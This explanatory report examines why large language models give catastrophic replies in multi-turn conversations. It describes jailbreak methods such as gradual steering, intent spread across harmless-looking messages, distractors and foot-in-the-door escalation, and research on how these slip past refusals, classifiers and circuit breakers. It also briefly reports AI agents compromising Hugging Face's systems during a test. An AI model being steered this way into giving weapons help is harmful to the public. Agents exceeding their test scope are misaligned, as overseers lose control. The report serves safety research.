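# Catastrophic responses from large language models in multi-turn dialogue and the risks to public safety

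## What a catastrophic response is and which harms it covers

A catastrophic response is a reply from a conversational language model that substantively helps someone cause harm on a mass or socially destructive scale. Examples include help with making a biological weapon, carrying out a bombing or attacking a power grid. Developers train their models to decline such requests, and a model will often do so when the request is plainly worded and sent on its own. But the same model may answer the request several messages into a conversation, even when the earlier messages had little to do with the subject. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) observed this in several large models in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*. Their definition of the problem is unusually exact and requires some background.

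### How a chat model replies and refuses

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it can estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in any passage. To write, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same message sent twice can get two different replies.

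A chat model does this with a transcript as its input. One user message together with the model's reply makes a turn. In the basic setup the model keeps no memory between turns: the application stores the conversation history, meaning all earlier messages and replies, and feeds it back to the model before each new reply. Wang and colleagues write this compactly. If $v_0, v_1, \dots$ are the user's messages and $r_0, r_1, \dots$ the replies, the history before message $i$ is

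$$ctx_i = (v_0, r_0, v_1, r_1, \dots, v_{i-1}, r_{i-1})$$

and the reply to message $i$ is $r_i = M(ctx_i, v_i)$, where $M$ stands for the model. The model therefore has two inputs, the new message and everything before it. A single-turn test, which sends one isolated prompt, leaves the history empty and only ever varies the message. A multi-turn test runs a conversation of several turns and varies both.

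After general training, developers show the model dangerous requests and reward it for refusing them, which means declining wholly or in part. This safety training shifts probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely reply to a dangerous request. Other replies remain possible because the training doesn't install a rule that blocks a topic.

For that reason developers add other safeguards, meaning measures that keep harmful replies from users. A common one is a classifier, a separate model that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared its flagship model for release, describes layers of trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and detection of abuse after it happens. Even so, no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by the Government Accountability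 Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. GAO sorts the known methods into role-play, gradual steering in small steps that look harmless, and automated search by other AI models. Gradual steering requires a multi-turn conversation.

Researchers measure jailbreaks with an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that end in a reply scored as harmful. Suppose a tester takes 10 dangerous objectives, tries each one 10 times, and gets exactly one harmful reply per objective. The attack success rate is 10% if the tester counts attempts, but 100% if the tester counts objectives for which any attempt worked. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for the same model and both be correct. Wang and colleagues remark that counting by objective is common in the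 literature, but they count by attempt in their own comparisons because it shows how hard a harmful reply was to get.

The judge is the model or person that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. For thousands of replies, it's nearly always a model. The judge's errors matter most when harmful replies are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a judge that catches all 20 but also flags 3% of the harmless ones will flag about 49 replies, and more than half of those will be false alarms.

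Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate, because some replies that do not refuse may be vague, wrong or useless. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% for Astra may include failed attacks.

### The working definition

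Wang and colleagues build their definition from three parts. They start with a harmful target, written $q^*$: a specific objective that could lead to a catastrophic outcome, such as building a bomb or synthesising a toxin. Then comes a judge, $J_{q^*}$, which reads a reply and returns 1 if the reply reveals the target and 0 if it doesn't. A catastrophic event occurs in a conversation of $n$ turns if any reply in it scores 1. What they want to know is the probability of that event,

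$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim D_n}\left[\,\exists\, i \in [0, n) \text{ such that } J_{q^*}(r_i) = 1\,\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a sequence of user messages and $D_n$ is the distribution from which the tester draws such sequences. Since nobody can run every possible conversation, they estimate the probability from samples and put statistical bounds on it.

If the five replies in a conversation score 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, a catastrophic response has occurred. This is true even though the model behaved well in the other four turns and refused again in the fifth, because the user already has the fourth reply.

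Under this "any reply" clause, longer conversations look worse even if conversation does nothing to weaken the model. If every reply had an independent 2% chance of scoring 1, the risk would be 2% over one turn and $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%, over five. Real replies aren't independent, since each one depends on the history, but anyone comparing a one-turn rate with a five-turn rate should take this effect into account.

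The targets in the main experiments come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use for safety testing. They include 28 chemical and biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios. A further category, illegal acts, is used as a secondary check. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, serves as the judge.

The definition fixes in advance what counts as failure, so nobody can argue afterward about whether a reply was "bad", and it applies to any model that accepts text. But it also leaves gaps that affect what can be concluded from a score of 1.

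The definition undercounts catastrophic responses when a harmful answer is split across replies, because the judge reads each reply separately. If a user collects a fifth of the answer in each of five replies, and no single reply reveals the target, none of them counts as catastrophic.

The count of catastrophic responses may be too high because the judge, GPT-4o, can recognise text that looks like an answer to the target but can't test whether it is accurate. A confident, wrong procedure reads much like a correct one. Wang and colleagues note that a model's answer to a harmful question can be incomplete or confused. They print the harmful replies only in shortened form, which is the right choice for safety but prevents readers from checking how usable the replies were.

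The third gap is scale. The paper describes catastrophic outcomes as "highly dangerous or socially damaging responses", citing California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. But the judge's score of 0 or 1 doesn't reflect how many people a harm could reach. Only the choice of target accounts for scale, and "cybercrime" includes much that falls short of mass harm.

### Breaking policy, giving help, causing a catastrophe

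People discussing chatbot safety often confuse a reply that breaks the developer's policy, a reply that gives usable help with causing harm, and an actual catastrophe, although the three are very different.

A model's reply breaches policy when it breaks the developer's rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation, and conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A model can therefore breach policy merely because its training lags behind the document. Many breaches are also trivial, as a rude joke may be.

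Whether a reply gives usable help depends on who receives it. Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to cause harm with the model, compared with other available means such as web search. A reply that would take a beginner a month to assemble may add nothing to what an expert can already do, and some correct replies may not help beginners because only an expert can act on them. Measuring uplift requires trials with human participants, which are slow and expensive, so most tests rely on the judge instead.

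A reply may score a 1 in a jailbreak test and still give little real uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sorts what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats into three tiers. The lowest tier is for models that give minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts, and its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A judge in a jailbreak test would very likely give such a reply a 1. The results differ because the score depends on whether the reply reveals the target, whereas the tier depends on whether the help changes what the person could do anyway.

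Finally, a catastrophe is an event that happens only if someone wants to cause it, has the money, materials, time and some skill, and is not stopped. Laboratory tests of chatbots measure none of these conditions. GAO mentions researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. If the claim is right, the response breached policy, but nobody was hurt, and whether it was usable help depends on the instructions.

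A reply can also help an attacker without breaching any policy. An answer about ventilation, crowd timings or software updates may be innocent by itself but useful to someone who has already asked the right questions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes high-severity cases in which the danger comes from the broader context, with no explicit request. Judging each reply separately against a policy will miss these cases, which is the reason to look at whole conversations.

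### The categories of harm

A language model can help someone cause mass harm by finding information, explaining it, troubleshooting a failed attempt, or planning an attack. The most important kind of help depends on the weapon.

**Chemical and biological weapons.** Developers treat this category in the most detail. OpenAI ranks finding and summarising published work low in its tiers, because a library or search engine does the same. Serious concern begins at the middle tier, which covers help that resembles direct contact with an expert: detailed, fitted to the user's situation, hard for a non-specialist to get from the open internet, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. A beginner with only written instructions gets stuck, because a page can't respond to what went wrong. In a conversation, the user can report a result, get a diagnosis and try again, so the form of help that raises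 the most concern also needs many turns.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, ranks biological threats above chemical ones because they could be more severe. Its worst case is a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission, comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. OpenAI believes that if the ability to create such an agent spread, millions of people could die, and society would have few defences.

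**Radiological and nuclear weapons.** Explanation counts for less here. The basic physics of a nuclear weapon is public, but the knowledge needed to make one work is extensive and classified. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, and a chatbot cannot supply either. Help with acquisition and concealment could matter, and the OpenAI rulebook defines the danger partly in those terms, as speeding up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". For radiological threats, it is enough that the model meaningfully enables someone to create one.

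Testing whether a model reveals nuclear secrets is also difficult, because the tester has to know the secrets. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the question outside a classified setting, so public evidence on this category will probably stay limited whatever the models can do.

**Explosives and mass violence.** Wang and colleagues list bombs first among catastrophic outcomes, but bombs hardly appear in the company thresholds. The likely reason is that, under its rulebook, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Bomb manuals existed long before chatbots, though OpenAI doesn't explicitly apply this reasoning to explosives.

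An attack with explosives or firearms needs less skill than a biological one and has happened far more often, so a modest amount of help may make more difference. Much of that help would be with planning, such as choosing a place, a time and a way in. Planning questions are hard to recognise as dangerous because people ask the same things for ordinary reasons. OpenAI reports that when GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it handles requests for help with planning violent attacks more safely than its predecessor. The company treats attack planning as a problem of model behaviour and sets no capability threshold for it.

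**Cyberattacks.** A model's reply can lead to harm more directly here than with pathogens, because working attack code requires only a computer and a target, not a laboratory. The help a model can give ranges from explaining a published flaw to finding an unpublished one, writing a program that exploits it, and running an entire operation. Even a mediocre attack can be dangerous when a model repeats it thousands of times. GAO cites an academic study in which generative AI cut the cost of phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, by more than 95%.

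Real use of AI is better documented for cyber operations than for other harms. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in these operations. Most of the operations are crimes of ordinary size, however, and a test that scores "cybercrime" will not separate help with them from help with much larger attacks.

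**Attacks on infrastructure.** An attacker can target power, water, hospitals and transport with code, explosives or physical sabotage, so the company frameworks have no separate level for infrastructure. They cover it under the cyber category, where OpenAI names hacking military or industrial systems as a route to catastrophe. The relevant help from a model is finding weak points and working out which failures would set off others. The financial half of the legal definitions also matters here, because a long blackout could cost billions while killing few people directly.

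### Where companies and legislatures draw the line

Wang and colleagues' definition applies to a reply, while company frameworks and laws apply to a model or the risk it creates. These frameworks and laws set their thresholds by the harm that could result.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. When OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, it described High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

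In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help that enables novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to create a known threat. The baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

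For cybersecurity, High means that the model removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical requires more autonomy. The model must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human involvement, or devise and execute novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal.

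A model rated High needs strong safeguards against misuse before it is released outside the company. If a model is rated Critical, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. Radiological and nuclear capability has neither level. OpenAI lists it as a research category, which it studies without fixed thresholds.

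Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar distinction between known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 risk threshold) and novel ones (CB-2).

The law sets a much lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the document that SB 53 requires of the company and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to 1 billion dollars of property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures are OpenAI's wording of its obligations, and the legal texts govern. The threshold of 50 deaths compares with "thousands" in OpenAI's own rulebook, and the financial thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

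OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the voluntary one serves the company's own approach to the most serious dangers. The governance framework uses the word "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks of Californian law and the systemic risks of European law, which hides where the two regimes differ. The framework lists four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A bombing that killed 60 people with a model's material help would exceed the figure but fit none of these categories.

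| Text | What it applies to | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Replies in one conversation | Any reply that reveals the harmful target; no casualty figure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities of a model | High and Critical, tied to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Risks from a model, under Californian and European rules | More than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars, from a single incident |
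| GAO | Content from generative AI | Any harmful content, including content that helps users harm themselves |

Company rules and laws also differ in who decides. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Laws give a role to people outside the company, such as state officials. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest of AI news, reported in November that New York's attorney general has created a special unit to enforce the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI that takes effect in January 2027.

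The limits that companies set can also change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In that breach, OpenAI's own AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

### Which models have reached which level

The clearest designation so far is in cybersecurity. OpenAI released its first model at the High level in February 2026, and later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also rated High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

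The evidence for the designation is fairly concrete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built complete attack chains against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face.

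That last condition applies to capability designations generally, which describe what a model can do with its safeguards loosened, not how often the public version does it for its users. OpenAI argues that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough to permit release. The 2025 rulebook requires a halt at Critical until such safeguards exist. OpenAI describes delays, including a two-week pause in certain training, followed by a restart under stricter controls. It is debatable whether this amounts to the halt the rulebook requires.

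Catastrophic responses are more serious when they come from a model designated High or Critical, though the designation doesn't make them more frequent. If a weak model reveals a harmful target, the user may get something close to an encyclopedia entry. The same lapse in a High or Critical model could give the user something that works. A count of lapses therefore means little unless the reader knows which model produced them. The most capable models also tend to have the most safeguards, which helps reduce the risk.

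The designations in biology and chemistry rest more on uncertainty than on demonstrated capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This caution is sensible, but it makes "treated as High" weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, a distinction newspapers seldom make.

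TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, four models in Google's Gemini 4 family, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic. A new release does not automatically keep its predecessor's level, since under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI measures its tracked capabilities again for each covered deployment. Companies' limits on who can use the new models suggest how risky they consider them. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that it has verified. OpenAI restricts its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI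 Limits Cyber Model*.

### Why self-harm and delusion usually fall outside

Some of the most serious conversations with chatbots involve no weapon. They include those in which the chatbot encourages a user in despair to self-harm, gives instructions for it, or keeps agreeing with a user who is losing touch with reality. GAO includes self-harm in its account of harmful content. It also describes a case that the definition of a catastrophic response does not cover, in which a system does harm inadvertently by failing to discourage a user's interest in self-harm.

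The most obvious reason for leaving these cases out is that each harms one person or one family, while every threshold above requires many victims or enormous losses. OpenAI says in its rulebook that it deliberately set a high threshold and that its other safety measures deal with harms below it.

A good objection to this is that harm spread across many separate conversations could also be large. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. If one in a million came to serious harm through a conversation, that would be 700 people in a week, many times the 50 in the governance framework. The framework would exclude them because it covers only harm "from a single incident", such as a bombing, and a chatbot that reinforces despair would harm people separately, in different homes. That phrase reflects a decision about what to regulate as a catastrophe, and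 it doesn't show that the total matters less.

The stronger reason, at least for anyone designing a test, is that Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't fit these harms. It requires a harmful target, fixed beforehand, that a reply can reveal. Some self-harm cases have one, such as when a user asks for a method, but cases of delusion rarely do. The user isn't trying to extract anything, no single reply need contain dangerous information, and the harm may come from the model's warm, constant agreement. A judge that compares each reply with a target would score every reply 0, even in a conversation that ended in a death. Such cases need a judge that tracks the user's condition over time. They also need safeguards that offer help, whereas safeguards against weapons withhold it.

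The boundary has exceptions. If a model reinforces a user's belief that strangers are persecuting him and then helps him plan an attack on a crowd, the replies that help him plan it meet the definition of a catastrophic response, regardless of how the conversation began.

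## Why a model answers in a conversation what it refuses in a single prompt

A model that refuses a request in the first message of a chat may answer the same request in the fifth. Its parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed throughout the conversation, and so does any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into it. Only the conversation history differs, so explaining the failure requires explaining how the earlier messages affect the model's response.

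Any explanation based on the conversation itself also has to fit the evidence better than a simpler one, which is that five messages give a user five chances to get an answer. The simpler explanation is surprisingly hard to rule out.

### What the earlier turns change

A bakery might put a chat assistant on its website and train it to keep the recipe for its best-known cake secret. If a customer's first message asks for the recipe, the assistant politely refuses.

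A model learns to refuse a harmful request from training examples in which people make that request in short exchanges. If the same request comes after two pages of friendly conversation, the input as a whole resembles those examples much less, even though the last message is identical. Whether the model still refuses depends on how well its training on short exchanges generalizes to long ones.

A customer who wants a bakery's recipe may never ask for it. She can ask which flour the bakery uses, how hot its ovens run and why the cake stays moist, and a bakery assistant should answer each question. A user can likewise spread a harmful request across innocuous-looking messages, and a safeguard that checks them one at a time will pass them all. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 published multi-turn jailbreaking methods, distinguishes these attacks from simple repetition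 of a forbidden request by this spreading of intent.

Messages late in a conversation can also be vague. "And how much of that?" means nothing by itself, but after a reply about the cake's filling, it is a request for a quantity in the secret recipe. The user doesn't have to name the cake or the filling because the assistant's earlier reply supplied the subject.

A model's earlier concessions may also make it more likely to answer the next request, because the most natural continuation of a transcript with eight helpful answers about cake is a ninth. Psychologists describe a similar effect in people, the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a bigger one. Li and colleagues test an attack named after this technique. The comparison is loose, because the usual explanation for people involves their wish to appear consistent, and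 a pattern in a model's input can affect its output without any such wish. If this account is right, each refusal in the history should also make the next one more likely, which matters for the argument about repeated tries.

### The same question, alone and in a dialogue

Wang and colleagues looked for these effects by comparing a model's replies to the same question asked alone and within a dialogue. They found two patterns.

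In one pattern, which they call the effect of distractors, three models refused a question related to a chemical weapon when it was asked alone but answered it when it was asked among others. The models were Mistral-Large, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards). In the bakery, a customer who asks for the recipe at once is refused, then gets it by asking again after some questions about the shop's history and its wedding cakes.

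In the other pattern, the questions depend on the earlier conversation for their meaning. Asked in isolation, they got useless answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 replied with generalities, while Meta's Llama 3.3 pointed out that the question mentioned a story it had not been told. Within a dialogue, the same questions produced replies about the specific dangerous substance, which Wang and colleagues count as catastrophic.

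Distractors and context call for different remedies. Distractors make the model answer a question it would otherwise refuse, so a more robust refusal would help. Context makes a vague answer specific, and in those examples the model had not refused the isolated question, so training it to refuse more firmly when asked directly would do little. The model would have to recognise what the vague question means after the earlier turns of the conversation.

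The evidence for both patterns is thin, though. Wang and colleagues say they saw them across their different ways of sampling conversations, but they give only a few examples of each and don't count how often a question flips from refusal to answer. Replies vary at random, so one refusal followed by one answer could be chance. The label "distractor" also doesn't quite fit. In the printed examples, most of the surrounding questions belong to the same broad field as the harmful target, so the dialogue may have supplied relevant context as well as distraction. Unrelated questions, like the ones about wedding cakes, would make a cleaner test.

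### How much the user has to supply

If the history does part of the user's work, it makes sense to ask how much work is left. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, set out a way to measure it. They begin with what one would ideally like to know, the total risk from a model $M$:

$$\text{Risk}(M) = \sum_{U,C,o} P(U)\; P(C \mid U, M)\; P(o \mid C, U, M)\; \text{Harm}(o)$$

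Here $U$ is a type of user who wants to do harm, $C$ a conversation that such a user might have, $o$ an output of the model, and $\text{Harm}(o)$ a score for how harmful the output is. This sum can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people want to do harm or what they would type. Burden and colleagues instead measure the effort it takes to reach a harmful output.

Their simpler measure is conversational length, the total length of everything the user writes:

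$$CL = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the user's message in turn $i$ and the model's replies don't count. In their example, a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is its population?" That makes 53 characters at 8 bits each, or 424 bits. The minimum conversational length of an output is the length of the shortest set of user messages that would produce it.

Length is a poor guide to effort, however. A long rambling story may take no skill to write, whereas a short coded string may take a lot. So the second measure, conversational complexity, uses Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A million repetitions of the letter A have a very low complexity, because a tiny program can print them. A random string of the same length has a high one, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Burden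 and colleagues add up the complexity of each user message, given the conversation history $h$ before it:

$$CC = K(u_1) + K(u_2 \mid h_1) + \dots + K(u_n \mid h_{n-1})$$

As with length, the minimum conversational complexity of an output is the lowest value among all the conversations that lead to it.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they estimate it with a second language model, $L$, which serves as a stand-in for a typical user:

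$$K(u_i \mid h_{i-1}) \approx -\log p_L(u_i \mid h_{i-1})$$

The term $p_L$ is the probability that this second model assigns to the message, given the history. With logarithms to base 2, a message with a 1 in 1,024 chance scores 10 bits, and one with about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance scores 20. "What is its population?" is an obvious follow-up to a reply about Paris but an odd way to open a chat, so the same four words score fewer bits in the second turn than in the first.

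A model's replies affect refusals because they add material to the conversation history, so the user's next message can be short, plain and predictable. Burden and colleagues show this with three illustrative conversations that end in the same harmful output.

| What the user wrote | Raw length | Estimate with GPT-2 | Estimate with GPT-3 | Estimate with LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt built around an invented story | 2,224 | 354 | 313 | 352 |
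| One short coded prompt | 128 | 108 | 115 | 134 |
| Two plain messages | 504 | 103 | 100 | 115 |

The two plain messages are about four times as long as the coded prompt, yet they score slightly lower in complexity under all three language models. With GPT-2 the difference is only 5 bits, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. But an ordinary person might type either message, which is why Burden and colleagues find this case the most worrying.

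The estimate can overstate a user's effort. Copying an elaborate prompt from a forum takes almost no work, but the prompt would score as highly complex. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions suit an average user better than a skilled writer of prompts. The minimum is also taken over every possible conversation, and an easier route may exist that nobody has tried, so any real collection of conversations can only provide an upper limit.

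### What happens inside the model

Both measures ignore the model's internal workings. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined these in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. As a model processes text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called a representation. In Llama-3-8B, the small open-weight model from Meta that they studied, each list has 4,096 entries. These numbers carry information about the meaning of the text, and researchers can train a classifier to extract some of it.

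Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained classifiers to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, using 2,400 single exchanges of each kind. The classifiers correctly labeled more than 99% of the word pieces in held-out single exchanges. The researchers then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, kept that reply fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read with it.

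The classifiers mostly labelled the reply as harmful when the input contained only the last turn. As the researchers restored more of the history, the share of harmful labels tended to fall, and adding one earlier turn usually accounted for most of the drop. When the model had the full conversation, the reply looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. The share of harmful labels rose again when the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the harmful request.

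The words under test never change, so any difference has to come from what precedes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no message in such a conversation is explicitly harmful, so the model's representations stay in a "benign" region from one turn to the next. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to produce the harmful reply but lacks the internal features that would normally accompany a refusal.

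They also tested which parts of the history matter. When they gave the model the entire exchange as one block of text, not divided by speaker, its representations barely differed from those for the original conversation. The effect therefore seems to come almost entirely from the content rather than the turn-taking. In practice, a conversation differs from a single prompt in that the model writes much of that content itself.

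Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some of the conversations, as one would expect if earlier concessions make later ones more likely. In others it made little difference, and the user's messages seem to have been the main influence. These results support the foot-in-the-door explanation somewhat, but only in some of the conversations.

The same paper has the best evidence that safety training on short exchanges carries over badly to longer ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both the ordinary Llama model and a version with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal representations and the reply becomes incoherent. The defence's training examples were single prompts with their replies. According to the developers of circuit breakers, the defence cut the average success rate of various single-turn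 attacks to 3.8%. An automated multi-turn attack still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the defended model, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary one.

The 3.8% and 54.2% rates are not strictly comparable. Each multi-turn attempt allowed up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try something else, and the automated judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' criteria. The benefit of the defence also varied widely by subject. It cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for an incendiary weapon, but only from 66.7% to 62.5% for a dangerous pathogen. With no more than 20 attempts for each subject and model, some of that variation is noise, but 54.2% is high enough to be a concern even allowing for a lot of noise.

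The evidence about representations comes from only five conversations, all using one kind of attack on two versions of one small model. The attack succeeded in all five, and without failed conversations for comparison, it's hard to know whether a benign-looking representation causes the harmful answer or merely accompanies any long chat. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that their classifiers, trained on single exchanges, may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

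### A formula for tipping points

In a more ambitious account, the physicists Johnson and Huo of George Washington University claim they can calculate when a model's output will turn bad. Their paper *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) derives a formula for a single attention head, the component of a language model that sets how much weight each earlier piece of text gets in choosing the next one. A longer treatment, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), extends the idea to whole models. The journal *Patterns* published the peer-reviewed work in October 2026.

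The idea is simpler than it sounds. Represent each piece of text as a vector, an arrow on a map of meanings. Call the user's prompt $P$, a desirable kind of output $B$ and an undesirable kind $D$. At each step the attention head blends everything written so far into one arrow, and the model produces whichever kind of output that arrow matches better. A dot product, written $P \cdot B$, measures the match between two arrows. At first the prompt favours $B$, so the model writes $B$. But each $B$ then joins the blend. If $B$ happens to match $D$ better than it matches itself, every good sentence moves the blend a little towards the bad one. Supposing for simplicity that all pieces of text get equal weight, the output tips once the number of good sentences, $n$, satisfies

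$$n > \frac{P \cdot (B - D)}{B \cdot (D - B)}$$

If the prompt favours the good output by 6 units and each good sentence favours the bad output by 2, they balance after three good sentences, and the output switches to bad after a fourth. If the denominator, here 2, is negative instead, each good sentence makes the next more likely to be good, and the output never switches. The published formula also includes the attention weights, which change the numbers but not the logic.

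Earlier conversation adds terms to the numerator of the fraction. The output tips sooner if that text leans towards the bad output, and later if it leans away. In the example, earlier text that favours the bad output by 4 units reduces the numerator from 6 to 2, and the output tips after the second good sentence. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) repeats the calculation at each turn, as the history grows.

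Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the pair tested the formula on seven small, older open models. In 19 of 21 cases, it correctly predicted whether the output would flip at once, later or never. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of 19. Both scores are good, but according to Nautilus the formula does less well when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a negation. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a separate demonstration with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which changing only the order of a few questions changed whether the answers were acceptable.

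This work probably doesn't directly explain why refusals weaken. UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses* reports that the tests used GPT-2 and two other older model families, Pythia and OPT. It also cites a criticism by Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, that the formula leaves out safety training, the main protection in modern systems. That omission is serious here because the formula can show how accumulated text moves a model from one sort of answer to another, but not how a trained refusal weakens.

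Johnson replies that newer systems work on the same mechanical principles. That may be true, and *Fusion-fission* offers some support for simplifying to one attention head, since running a fuller version of the machinery moved the tipping point by only about one step on average. But that test covered one layer-sized block with random weights, and training changes the weights. According to Nautilus, the pair couldn't test ChatGPT or Claude because the companies keep the inner workings closed. Open-weight models with safety training exist, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the internals of one in 2025. Testing the formula on such a model seems the natural next step.

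### More turns, or just more tries?

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a harmful request each time a user sends it, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one answer in ten tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

or 65%. On this view a multi-turn test reports more harmful replies simply because it buys more tickets in the lottery.

Published comparisons often can't rule out that an attack succeeds because it gets more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates multi-turn attacks into their components, criticizes existing methods for bundling together the messages, the rules for retrying or changing direction, and the number of turns. When one method beats another, the cause may be better messages or "simply a larger search budget". Bullwinkel and colleagues' attack, for example, allows ten turns and ten chances to backtrack.

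The 65% is an upper limit, though, because it assumes that every request has the same 10% chance of being answered on each try. If the model instead always answers a tenth of the requests and always refuses the rest, the average is still 10%, but ten tries will get only 10% of the requests answered. Real models are presumably somewhere in between.

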